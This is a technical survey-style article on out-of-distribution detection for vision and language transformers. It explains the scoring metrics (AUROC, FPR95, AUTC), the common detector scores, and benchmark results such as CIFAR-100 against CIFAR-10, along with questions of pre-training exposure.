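# Out-of-distribution detection for vision and language transformers: how the benchmarks are built and what they measure

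## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs unlike the ones a machine-learning model has learned to handle. A classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classifier may even do so with high confidence, because an airplane can happen to have the features that separate cats from dogs. An OOD detector computes a number for each input, called the OOD score, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the input goes to a person or gets no answer.

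New photographs of cats and dogs are in-distribution (ID) for this classifier, and the airplane is out-of-distribution (OOD). Papers define OOD in different ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines an image as OOD if its true class is missing from the classifier's list. *AP-OOD* (2026), which deals with language models, defines an input as OOD if its density under the training distribution is below some cutoff. A badly blurred photograph of a dog can be ID under the first definition and OOD under the second, because "dog" is still the right answer but hardly any training picture looks like it.

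Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of shift. Semantic shift introduces classes absent from the ID label set, as the airplane does. Covariate shift changes how an input looks or reads but not its correct label. Examples are blur, a cartoon style and a different hospital scanner. Most benchmarks test for semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues also run a "full-spectrum" version that treats altered pictures of the known classes as ID, so flagging a cartoon dog counts as a mistake.

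OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to detect. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf would be near-OOD because it closely resembles the ID data, and a page of printed digits would be far-OOD. There is no agreed boundary between near and far. For small image collections, Zhang and colleagues sort OOD datasets by their content. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover a wide range of objects, they found content too ambiguous and sorted by how well existing detectors performed, so "near" on that benchmark partly means that a dataset was hard for the detectors of 2023.

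### The standard test and its two numbers

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the usual test for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term and with repurposing existing datasets as OOD data, at a time when anomaly detection research often relied on poor or proprietary data.

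The procedure has changed little since. A researcher picks one dataset as ID and trains or adapts a classifier on it. The detector then scores the ID test set and several other datasets with different classes, and each pairing yields a summary number that requires no choice of threshold. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues use 9,000 test images as the ID side. Their near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, and Tiny ImageNet, from which they removed 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR classes. Their far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues also keep separate OOD images for tuning, because several earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test data.

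The usual summary metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.4, giving eight ID–OOD pairs. All four ID inputs score higher than the OOD input at 0.4, but only two score higher than the one at 0.7. The ID input therefore scores higher in six of the eight pairs, for an AUROC of 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

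FPR95 measures a detector at a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. A "false positive" is an OOD input wrongly accepted as ID. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defined the measure this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does.

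Other papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on graph data, describes it as the rate at which ID samples are flagged as OOD. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), who review the metrics in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, trace the confusion to papers that disagree on which class is "positive", and they warn that FPR95 figures from two such papers are not comparable. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, mixes the conventions by treating OOD as the positive class but setting the threshold on ID data. The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, since swapping the classes and reversing the scores gives the same value. That choice matters in practice for FPR95, because developers have the ID data needed to set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, but a threshold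 that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of inputs that nobody can foresee.

### What a pre-trained transformer supplies

A transformer is a neural network that cuts its input into pieces, such as word fragments or square patches of an image, and gives each piece a vector of numbers. Each layer updates every vector using the others. The model is first pre-trained on a large general collection, before anyone has a particular task in mind. BERT, a text model, learns by filling in missing words, while a vision transformer (ViT) typically learns by classifying a very large set of labelled photographs. A detector uses the feature vector that the trained model produces for each input. This vector contains several hundred numbers, usually taken from the layer just before the output, and similar inputs have vectors that are close together.

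A classifier needs one more layer, which turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled ID data, and usually adjusts the whole network along with the new layer. Without fine-tuning, a model such as ViT or BERT has no logits for the ID classes, so only scores built on features can be used. For this reason, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) had to leave out the confidence baseline when they compared models without fine-tuning in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*.

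CLIP can serve as a zero-shot detector, which works from a list of in-distribution (ID) class names with no training on ID images. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained together on captioned pictures, so that an image and a fitting caption land close to each other in a shared space. A user can type "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", measure how close a new picture lies to each phrase, and treat the similarities as logits.

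Pre-training makes it harder to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a model. A vision transformer fine-tuned on cats and dogs has very probably processed thousands of airplane images beforehand. For such a model, OOD means outside the benchmark's chosen list of labels, and the pre-training data may include many images of the OOD objects.

### The common scores

In the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input, though several of the original papers use the opposite sign. The logits of an input over K classes are f_1, …, f_K.

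Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the score is the largest of them:

MSP = max over k of exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

The baseline relies on the observation that classifiers tend to give lower top probabilities to strange inputs than to ordinary ones. The probability itself can be badly misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel's handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but its confidence on real digits was higher still, and the AUROC was 90%. Results on text were mixed. A film-review classifier separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%, while a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text reached only 61% against weblogs, whose style is close to newswire.

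MSP has a weakness when a classifier has hundreds of similar classes. A clear photograph of a terrier may split its probability among several terrier breeds, and the top value drops although nothing about the picture is unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest raw logit instead:

Maximum logit = max over k of f_k

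The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits. Energy is low for familiar inputs, so the OOD score is its negative:

Negative energy = log(exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

Invented logits for the cat-and-dog classifier show how the three scores differ.

| Input | Cat logit | Dog logit | MSP | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
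|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 9 | 2 | 0.999 | 9 | 9.00 |
| A cat and a dog together | 9 | 9 | 0.500 | 9 | 9.69 |
| An airplane | 5 | −2 | 0.999 | 5 | 5.00 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the cat and the airplane get the same MSP, and the picture of both pets is ranked as the most out-of-distribution of the three. The other two scores also depend on the overall level of the logits, and they rank the airplane as the most out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern in a pair of real images. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

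The energy score therefore works only if familiar inputs have larger logits than unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues argue that they should, because training raises the logit of the correct class on ID data and the log of the summed exponentials follows the largest logit. Training doesn't guarantee this, since adding the same constant to every logit of an input changes its energy but not the training loss. Energy still helped in their experiments with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where mean FPR95 over six OOD sets fell from 51% with MSP to 33% with energy.

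The advantage of using the maximum logit depends heavily on the test. With the scene dataset Places365 as the ID data, Hendrycks and colleagues report that mean AUROC rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. More than half of that gain came from one OOD set of computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types missing from the label set, a much more realistic test, it rose from 61% to 64%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the two scores were almost level at 90.08% and 90.22%.

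Another family of scores works on the feature vector and ignores the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They average the training features of each class c to get a mean μ_c, and pool the deviations from these means into one covariance matrix Σ. For a new input with features z, the score is

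Mahalanobis score = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the training features barely vary. Lee and colleagues justify the score by noting that if each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds share one shape, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. From this they infer that features trained with softmax might be Gaussian. The implication runs only from clouds to softmax, however, and when Sun and colleagues later tested such features for normality, the features failed.

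The Mahalanobis score still worked well with two additions. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers, FPR95 was 67.5% for MSP and 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues lowered the Mahalanobis figure to 3.6% by adding a small perturbation to each input and taking a weighted sum of the scores from the network's layers. Zhang and colleagues count this paper among those that tuned their settings on test samples, although Lee and colleagues say that tuning on ID data alone preserved the performance.

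Near-OOD inputs gave the method trouble. Ren and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and split the distance into its separate directions. In the 120 directions of greatest variance the OOD images lay farther out than the ID images. In the rest, both kinds of image lay equally far out, and these directions contributed so much to the sum that they drowned the useful ones. The remedy was to subtract a background term:

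Relative Mahalanobis score = −min over c of (MD_c − MD_0)

MD_c is the squared distance to class c, and MD_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. Subtracting MD_0 from MD_c gives a relative score that cancels whatever the classes have in common. This raised AUROC from 75% to 81%. On a set of requests to a virtual assistant, using BERT features without fine-tuning, it raised AUROC from 75.5% to 92.0%. Fine-tuning made the correction unnecessary there, with the plain score reaching 97.9% and the relative score 97.6%. On DNA sequences, the relative score was still better after fine-tuning, at 72% against 56% for the plain score.

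Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They scale every feature vector to length one, measure the distance from the new input to each training example, and take the k-th smallest:

Nearest-neighbour score = −‖z − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is the k-th nearest training vector; they used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Mean FPR95 over five OOD sets was 29% for this score and 38% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The individual results vary far more than the means. Mahalanobis distance let through 9% of the house numbers against 28% for nearest neighbours, and 84% of the Places365 scenes against 48%. A different selection of OOD sets could have reversed the verdict.

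Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that no score can outperform the density ratio p_ID(x) / p_OOD(x). Nobody can compute this ratio in practice, because p_OOD describes inputs that have not arrived yet. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances approximate only the numerator. The relative Mahalanobis score is a ratio, but its denominator comes from pooled ID data, as a substitute for the unknown p_OOD.

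### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, and a user of the detector cares about that a great deal. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are OOD. A detector with an FPR95 of 20% lets 20 of the 100 through and catches 80. Its threshold accepts 95% of the 9,900 ID inputs, so it also flags the other 5%, which is 495 inputs. Of 575 alarms, 80 are right: about 14%. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector with the same threshold would be right in 94% of its alarms. For a share π of OOD inputs and an FPR95 of F, the fraction of correct alarms is

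π(1 − F) / [π(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − π)]

With F at 20%, OOD inputs have to make up about 6% of the stream before even half of the alarms are right.

*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for a related task, detecting unusual events in surveillance video. At a threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames, the median false-alarm rate was 26,406 an hour, even though the detectors were tested on the same dataset used to calibrate them. The audit used 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour.

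Hendrycks and Gimpel knew of the problem and also reported AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. The film-review classifier with the AUROC of 95% had an AUPR of 60% with product reviews as the positive class, where random guessing would give 11%, and 99% with film reviews as the positive class, where guessing would give 89%. But AUPR depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set, which is often very different from the proportion in real use. In their largest CIFAR-10 test, 76% of the images were OOD, and AUPR for the OOD class was 98%.

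### Objections to the metrics and proposed replacements

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector gets 100% whether the gap between its ID and OOD scores is wide or narrow, but a narrow gap leaves little room for error in setting the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to distinguish these cases. They scale the scores from 0 to 1 and plot the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged and the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at each threshold. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves. It is 0 when all ID scores are at one end of the scale and all OOD scores are at the other, and 0.5 for a random detector.

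AUROC and AUTC can disagree on real detectors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN, a refinement of MSP, with SNGP, a network whose output layer is sensitive to distance from the training data. On CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had the better AUROC (99.1% to 97.4%) but the worse AUTC (33.6% to 26.4%). AUTC also changes when the scores are rescaled, as its inventors acknowledge. For example, squaring scores that lie between 0 and 1 preserves their order, so thresholds can still split the inputs in the same ways, but the AUTC changes. Logits and distances have no natural 0-to-1 scale, so AUTC is a doubtful way to compare different kinds of scores. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), an applied paper on arc welding, discusses AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR95.

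Their complaint about thresholds is harder to dismiss. Many evaluations in effect choose a new threshold for every OOD dataset, while a deployed system has to use the same one for all inputs. At a single threshold that flagged 5% of ID images, ODIN missed 4% of Tiny ImageNet and 51% of the house numbers. A threshold chosen for the house numbers would have made both the share of ID images flagged and the share of house numbers missed 18.5%. The complaint doesn't apply to FPR95 when the threshold is fixed on ID data.

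Which of two methods scores better can depend on whether they are compared by FPR95 or AUROC. When Liu and colleagues used texture photographs as the OOD set, energy had a lower (better) FPR95 than MSP, 53% to 59%, but also a lower (worse) AUROC, 85% to 88.5%. Both metrics are also estimated from finite samples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) shows that the estimates shift with the calibration data and proposes versions of AUROC and FPR based on conformal prediction, a method for giving a model's outputs statistical guarantees.

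A deeper objection is that separating ID from OOD inputs is only part of what a user wants. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, consider a system that should refuse OOD inputs and correctly classify the ID inputs it accepts. They prove that the best rule for refusing an input adds the classifier's expected error on that input to a multiple of the ratio p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x). A pure OOD detector supplies only the ratio. Their replacement metric is the error rate on accepted ID inputs, subject to limits such as accepting at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. On synthetic data, they compared three detectors with AUROCs of 0.88, 0.86 and 0.76. OSCR, a metric that also takes account of classification accuracy, ranked them in the opposite order. Under the proposed metric, the detector with an AUROC of 0.86 was best,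 with 14.3% error against 15.7% for the one with 0.88, and the third could not meet the limits.

Paplhám and colleagues found a similar mismatch with real images. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image, once by OOD detection and once by how well each method picked out avoidable error, meaning error beyond what the image's ambiguity makes inevitable. The rank correlation was 0.18 with near-OOD sets and 0.04 with far-OOD sets, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, so a good AUROC does not show that a score will prevent mistakes. A score with a poor AUROC can still be useful. In some cases in *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, AUROC was near chance on average, but abstaining on the lowest-ranked inputs still typically reduced prediction error.

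### The choices behind every benchmark

The builder of an OOD detection benchmark must decide what counts as ID, what counts as OOD and which error matters. The ID data may be defined by a list of classes or a whole body of text, and may or may not include restyled versions of familiar things. The builder also chooses near or far OOD datasets and decides how carefully to clean them. If dogs are an ID class, an OOD set of street scenes with a few dogs left in it has ID contamination, and the benchmark penalizes a detector for correctly accepting the dogs.

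AUROC looks the same for new-class detection and failure detection, so it is easy to overlook which one a benchmark measures. In new-class detection, the detector should flag inputs whose class is missing from the ID label set. In failure detection, it should flag any input the classifier gets wrong, regardless of where the input came from. If the cat-and-dog classifier mistakes a hairless cat for a dog and the detector flags the picture, the flag counts as a false alarm in new-class detection and as a success in failure detection.

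## CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10: the early gains from pre-trained vision transformers

One of the most widely used near-OOD tests for images uses CIFAR-100 as the ID data and the test images of CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Both datasets contain photographs 32 pixels square. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 100 classes, such as fox, kangaroo, bus and pickup truck. CIFAR-10 has ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The datasets share no class names, so a detector built on a CIFAR-100 classifier should accept a fox and flag a cat.

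The test is hard because many of the OOD images belong to classes closely related to an ID class, and both datasets have the same resolution and style. Before *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021), several methods had an AUROC close to 99% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and images of house numbers as the OOD data, but the best published result against CIFAR-10 was about 85%. Zhang and colleagues still list CIFAR-10 as a near-OOD set for CIFAR-100.

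### The results of 2021

Fort and colleagues started from vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled dataset of about 21,800 classes. They fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-100, then computed MSP and the Mahalanobis score, using the features from the layer before the logits for the Mahalanobis score. For comparison they did the same with BiT, a convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutional layers nor attention. All the models in the table were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

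| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT R101x3 (larger) | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer B/16 | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with a convolutional first stage | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| ViT-L/16 (larger) | 94.7% | 98.0% | 94.3% |

The ViT with a convolutional first stage achieved the headline AUROC of 96%. The smaller BiT model fell short of the old record despite pre-training on a huge labelled dataset, so such pre-training was not enough by itself. Classification accuracy does not explain the ranking either, since the larger BiT model was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16 but its AUROC was five points lower. Among the ViTs, however, accuracy and AUROC rose together, both during fine-tuning and from the base model to the large one. Fort and colleagues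 conclude that pre-training helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. Because MLP-Mixer does not use attention, its result also means that attention is not essential to the gain.

Fort and colleagues also had one of their group take the test. In three sessions covering 3,780 images, the person saw 20 pictures at a time and clicked on those that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class, reaching an AUROC of 95.9%. They point out that this was easier than the reverse task, because the person had to remember only ten classes. Unlike the network, the person also knew what the OOD classes were.

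The two scores of 96% are less alike than they look. A click is a yes-or-no answer, and for such answers AUROC equals the average of two shares: the CIFAR-10 images clicked and the CIFAR-100 images left alone. The person was therefore right about 96% of the time on average. At a threshold that caught 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the network wrongly flagged 18.7% of CIFAR-100 images, for an average of 88%. (Fort and colleagues call the 18.7% FPR95, because they treat OOD as the positive class.)

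To find out how much the pre-training labels contributed, they fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pre-trained with DINO, a self-supervised method that uses images without labels. It reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and an AUROC of 88.8%. They compared it with a ViT-B/16 pre-trained with labels, stopping that model's fine-tuning early at 88.7% accuracy, and its AUROC was 93.1%. Pre-training with labels thus seems to add about four points of AUROC at nearly equal accuracy, though the DINO model still beat the old record.

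Fort and colleagues describe the DINO model as pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, used DINO models pre-trained on ImageNet-1K, a much smaller collection with 1,000 classes. They note that most self-supervised models for the larger collections are not public. If the 2021 experiment also used an ImageNet-1K model, part of the four-point difference comes from having fewer pre-training images.

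### Adding a few outliers, or only their names

Fort and colleagues next gave the detector some help. In few-shot outlier exposure, the developer has a handful of OOD images and trains a simple classifier on the network's features, with the 100 ID classes and the ten OOD classes as possible answers. The OOD score is the total probability of the ID classes:

Outlier-exposure score = p_1 + … + p_100

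One image per OOD class, ten images in all, raised AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%. Ten per class raised it to 99.46%, and a hundred to 99.67%. Without fine-tuning, AUROC was only 88.7% with one image per class and 95.7% with ten.

These examples came from the same ten classes as the test images, so the detector had to recognise ten extra classes from a few samples of each, rather than unfamiliar things in general. Outlier exposure supplies information about the denominator of the ideal score, p_ID(x) / p_OOD(x). Fort and colleagues have in mind teams that are willing to collect known outliers, or that retrain a model whenever a new kind appears. The results are relevant to those teams, but they don't measure how the detector would treat outliers from any other class.

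The last experiment used CLIP and no training images from either collection. With only the CIFAR-100 class names, CLIP reached an AUROC of 69.5%. Fort and colleagues then added the ten CIFAR-10 names to the list, applied softmax to all 110 similarities, and again summed the probabilities of the ID classes. AUROC rose to 94.7% (94.8% in the paper's summary), but here too the method used a description of exactly the outliers in the test. When the extra names were instead "the opposite of" each CIFAR-100 class, AUROC was 61.4%, lower than with no extra names.

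### Were the OOD classes unfamiliar?

Among the CIFAR-10 images that the fine-tuned ViT scored as most in-distribution, Fort and colleagues found a fox labelled as a cat, a kangaroo labelled as a deer and a tractor labelled as a truck. Fox, kangaroo and tractor are all CIFAR-100 classes, so these images are ID contamination, and the benchmark counts the network's correct scores as mistakes. Other cases are ambiguous. Many CIFAR-10 "automobiles" are vans, which also appear under "bus" in CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 trucks resemble CIFAR-100 pickup trucks.

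However, outright mislabelling can't be common. A mislabelled fox should score higher than about half of the ID images, so if such images made up a share m of the OOD set, AUROC could not exceed roughly 1 − m/2. Outlier exposure reached an AUROC of 99.67%, so m is at most about 0.7%.

The ViT was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from broad terms to narrow ones. Those classes include all ten in CIFAR-10, along with many breeds of dog and types of ship. The ViT had therefore learned to label cats and trucks before it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-10 classes were unseen only during fine-tuning.

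*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues raised this objection to the reverse test, in which CIFAR-10 is the ID data. They remarked that the overlap with ImageNet-21k might partly explain the advantage of pre-trained models. Miyai and colleagues instead count CIFAR images as new to an ImageNet model because their resolution is so low. Both CIFAR datasets show familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, so the disagreement is over whether class or appearance makes an image familiar.

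If exposure during pre-training is a leak, the 96% shows only that a network can separate categories it has already learned, and is little evidence of how it would handle objects absent from its pre-training. The opposing view is that broad exposure is the legitimate benefit of pre-training. A person who sorts these pictures also knows what a cat is, and nobody considers that cheating. Fort and colleagues similarly compare a person's general knowledge of the ten classes to what a transformer gains from broad pre-training. A developer whose classifier handles 100 kinds of object will also want it to reject ordinary objects outside the list, whether or not they appeared in its pre-training data.

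Bitterwolf and colleagues checked how far exposure to the OOD classes during pre-training accounts for the gains, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. Their OOD set, NINCO, has 64 classes of photographs that they inspected by hand for ImageNet-1K objects. Of these classes, 55 overlap with ImageNet-21k and nine do not. If exposure were the main cause of the gains, pre-training should have helped more on the 55 than on the nine. They found no substantial difference, but they warn that the two groups differ in difficulty as well as size.

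Their detailed figures vary more than that conclusion suggests. Seven of the architectures appear both with and without ImageNet-21k pre-training. With MSP as the score, pre-training improved FPR95 more on the overlapping classes for all seven, though in one case the difference was only half a point. With the Mahalanobis score, six of the seven improved more on the classes without overlap. The exception was the ViT, the architecture behind the CIFAR result, whose FPR95 fell by 34 points on the overlapping classes and by 25 points on the others. Nine classes are too few to conclude much from the gap between 34 and 25, but a 25-point improvement on classes missing from the pre-training labels is hard to attribute to a leak.

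The DNA experiment by Fort and colleagues also suggests that pre-training can help without exposure to the test classes. The ID data were stretches of DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD test data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. They pre-trained a BERT-style network to fill in masked letters, using the ID training data and a validation set that included OOD bacteria discovered from 2011 to 2016. Although the test classes were absent from the pre-training data, AUROC with the Mahalanobis score rose to 77.5%, from 64.8% for an older convolutional network. The change of architecture may account for some of that gain. The result is also far below the 96% reached on images, so exposure could still matter there.

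Miyai and colleagues found that exposure to similar images during pre-training can even make detection worse. They froze networks pre-trained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-100. Their OOD images were held-out ImageNet photographs, which closely resemble the pre-training data. With MSP as the score, a small ViT pre-trained with labels had an AUROC of 89.5%, while the version pre-trained with DINO, a self-supervised method, had 56.6%, not much better than guessing. Their explanation is that training with labels gathers the images of each ImageNet class into a tight cluster, which tends to stay clear of the regions that the new classifier assigns to ID classes. Self-supervised training leaves the images of a class more scattered, so some land inside those regions.

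The DINO features still contained the information needed to detect OOD images. When Miyai and colleagues ignored the classifier and measured nearest-neighbour distances between frozen features, AUROC rose to 100%. Picture quality may explain part of this result, because enlarged CIFAR images are blurry and ImageNet photographs are sharp. But the same method still reached 99.9% when the ID data was Food-101, a set of ordinary food photographs.

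A different kind of leak occurs when an OOD class is left in the data used to fit the detector. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) ran a diagnostic for this leak on 24 standard pairs. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of the pair.

### Frozen features without labels

Fort and colleagues used labels both to fine-tune the network and to compute class means for the Mahalanobis score. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) avoided both uses in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They kept each pre-trained network frozen, passed unlabelled ID data through it, and fitted a detector to the resulting features. The study covers 59 combinations of network and task.

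One of their two detectors is a Mahalanobis distance to a single mean, with a single covariance matrix for all the ID features. This is the quantity MD_0 that Ren and colleagues had subtracted as background in the relative Mahalanobis score. The other detector, ReSCOPED, examines the features locally. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the ID feature vectors. From this model it estimates s(z), the direction and steepness with which the log density rises at a feature vector z, and then computes

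T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / −tr(∇s(z))

where the denominator measures how sharply the log density curves. If the features followed a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, most of them would lie at a distance of about √d from the centre, where T is 1. At twice that distance T would be 4, and at the centre it would be 0. An input counts as familiar if its value of T is common among the ID data, so ReSCOPED can flag a point that is suspiciously close to the centre, which a Mahalanobis distance would rate as the most familiar of all.

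On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% with the large version of DINOv3, a recent self-supervised vision transformer. Barkley and colleagues describe this as closely matching fine-tuned models. Their result is about two points below the 96.2% reached in 2021 and almost four below the fine-tuned ViT-L/16, which is a fairer comparison for a large model. It is still well above 85%, the earlier record for methods with full access to the labels.

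They give more detail for the reverse test, which uses CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Fort and colleagues' best figure on that test was 98.5%.

| Frozen model | AUROC, single-mean Mahalanobis | AUROC, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, pre-trained with labels | 86.9% | 75.9% |
| DINOv1, base | 89.5% | 81.9% |
| DINOv2, base | 95.2% | 89.4% |
| DINOv3, small | 86.4% | 86.4% |
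| DINOv3, base | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| DINOv3, large | 97.0% | 96.9% |

All three self-supervised base models did better than the base model trained with labels. The advantage of labels in the 2021 ablation, which used fine-tuning and class means, does not carry over to this setting. With the Mahalanobis score, DINOv2 beat the newer DINOv3 at the same size.

Barkley and colleagues' main claim is that the choice of detector matters less as the frozen model improves. On CIFAR, the gap between detectors could shrink just because scores are near the maximum, so they also tested with 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data and NINCO and another near-OOD set as the OOD data. There the average gap narrowed from 9.3 points for the small DINOv3 to 3.7 for the base version and 0.5 for the large one. The large model averaged about 88% with either detector, so both still had room to improve.

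For text, they averaged a model's vectors over all the words in an input. On CLINC150, the set of virtual-assistant requests that Ren and colleagues also used, the Mahalanobis score rose from 79.1% with BERT to 90.3% with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and ReSCOPED rose from 81.5% to 90.0%. With film reviews as the ID data and text from other sources as the OOD data, Mahalanobis fell from 96.5% with BERT to 95.1% with Qwen3-4B, while ReSCOPED rose from 80.2% to 94.9%. The larger model nearly closed the gap between the two detectors but did not improve on the best BERT result.

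Barkley and colleagues write that these text results rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. However, the fine-tuned methods in their CLINC150 comparison, which reached at most 82.1%, did not use class labels. Ren and colleagues reached 92.0% using labels and frozen BERT features, which is higher than any of the label-free results, so labels are worth using when they are available. The label-free approach is appealing in practice because it can run on a model already in use. ReSCOPED adds about 5 milliseconds per request to Qwen3-4B and could reject a request before the model starts writing an answer.

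The study only partly addresses the dispute over exposure. Its self-supervised models were trained without labels such as "cat", so a high score on the CIFAR pair does not require category labels in pre-training. But DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images, which must include many cats and trucks, and none of the experiments compares models pre-trained with and without images of the OOD objects. Barkley and colleagues caution that they tested only two kinds of detector and that their findings may not extend to other models or to harder shifts.

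## ImageNet test sets that contain ImageNet objects

The CIFAR tests use tiny images and at most 100 ID classes. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, argued that results on these tests do not reliably predict how detectors perform on larger problems. They trained a network on growing subsets of ImageNet-1K, and the average FPR95 of MSP rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with all 1,000.

Huang and Li therefore assembled a larger test, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and four OOD sets. One has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species from iNaturalist, a collection of nature pictures. Two come from the scene collections SUN and Places, each with 10,000 images of 50 kinds of scene, such as forest paths and icebergs. The fourth is all 5,640 images in Textures, which show patterns such as stripes and cobwebs. Huang and Li picked the plant and scene classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet-1K.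 Of the 50 scene names, 38 are the same in SUN and Places, so an average over the four sets nearly counts one test twice.

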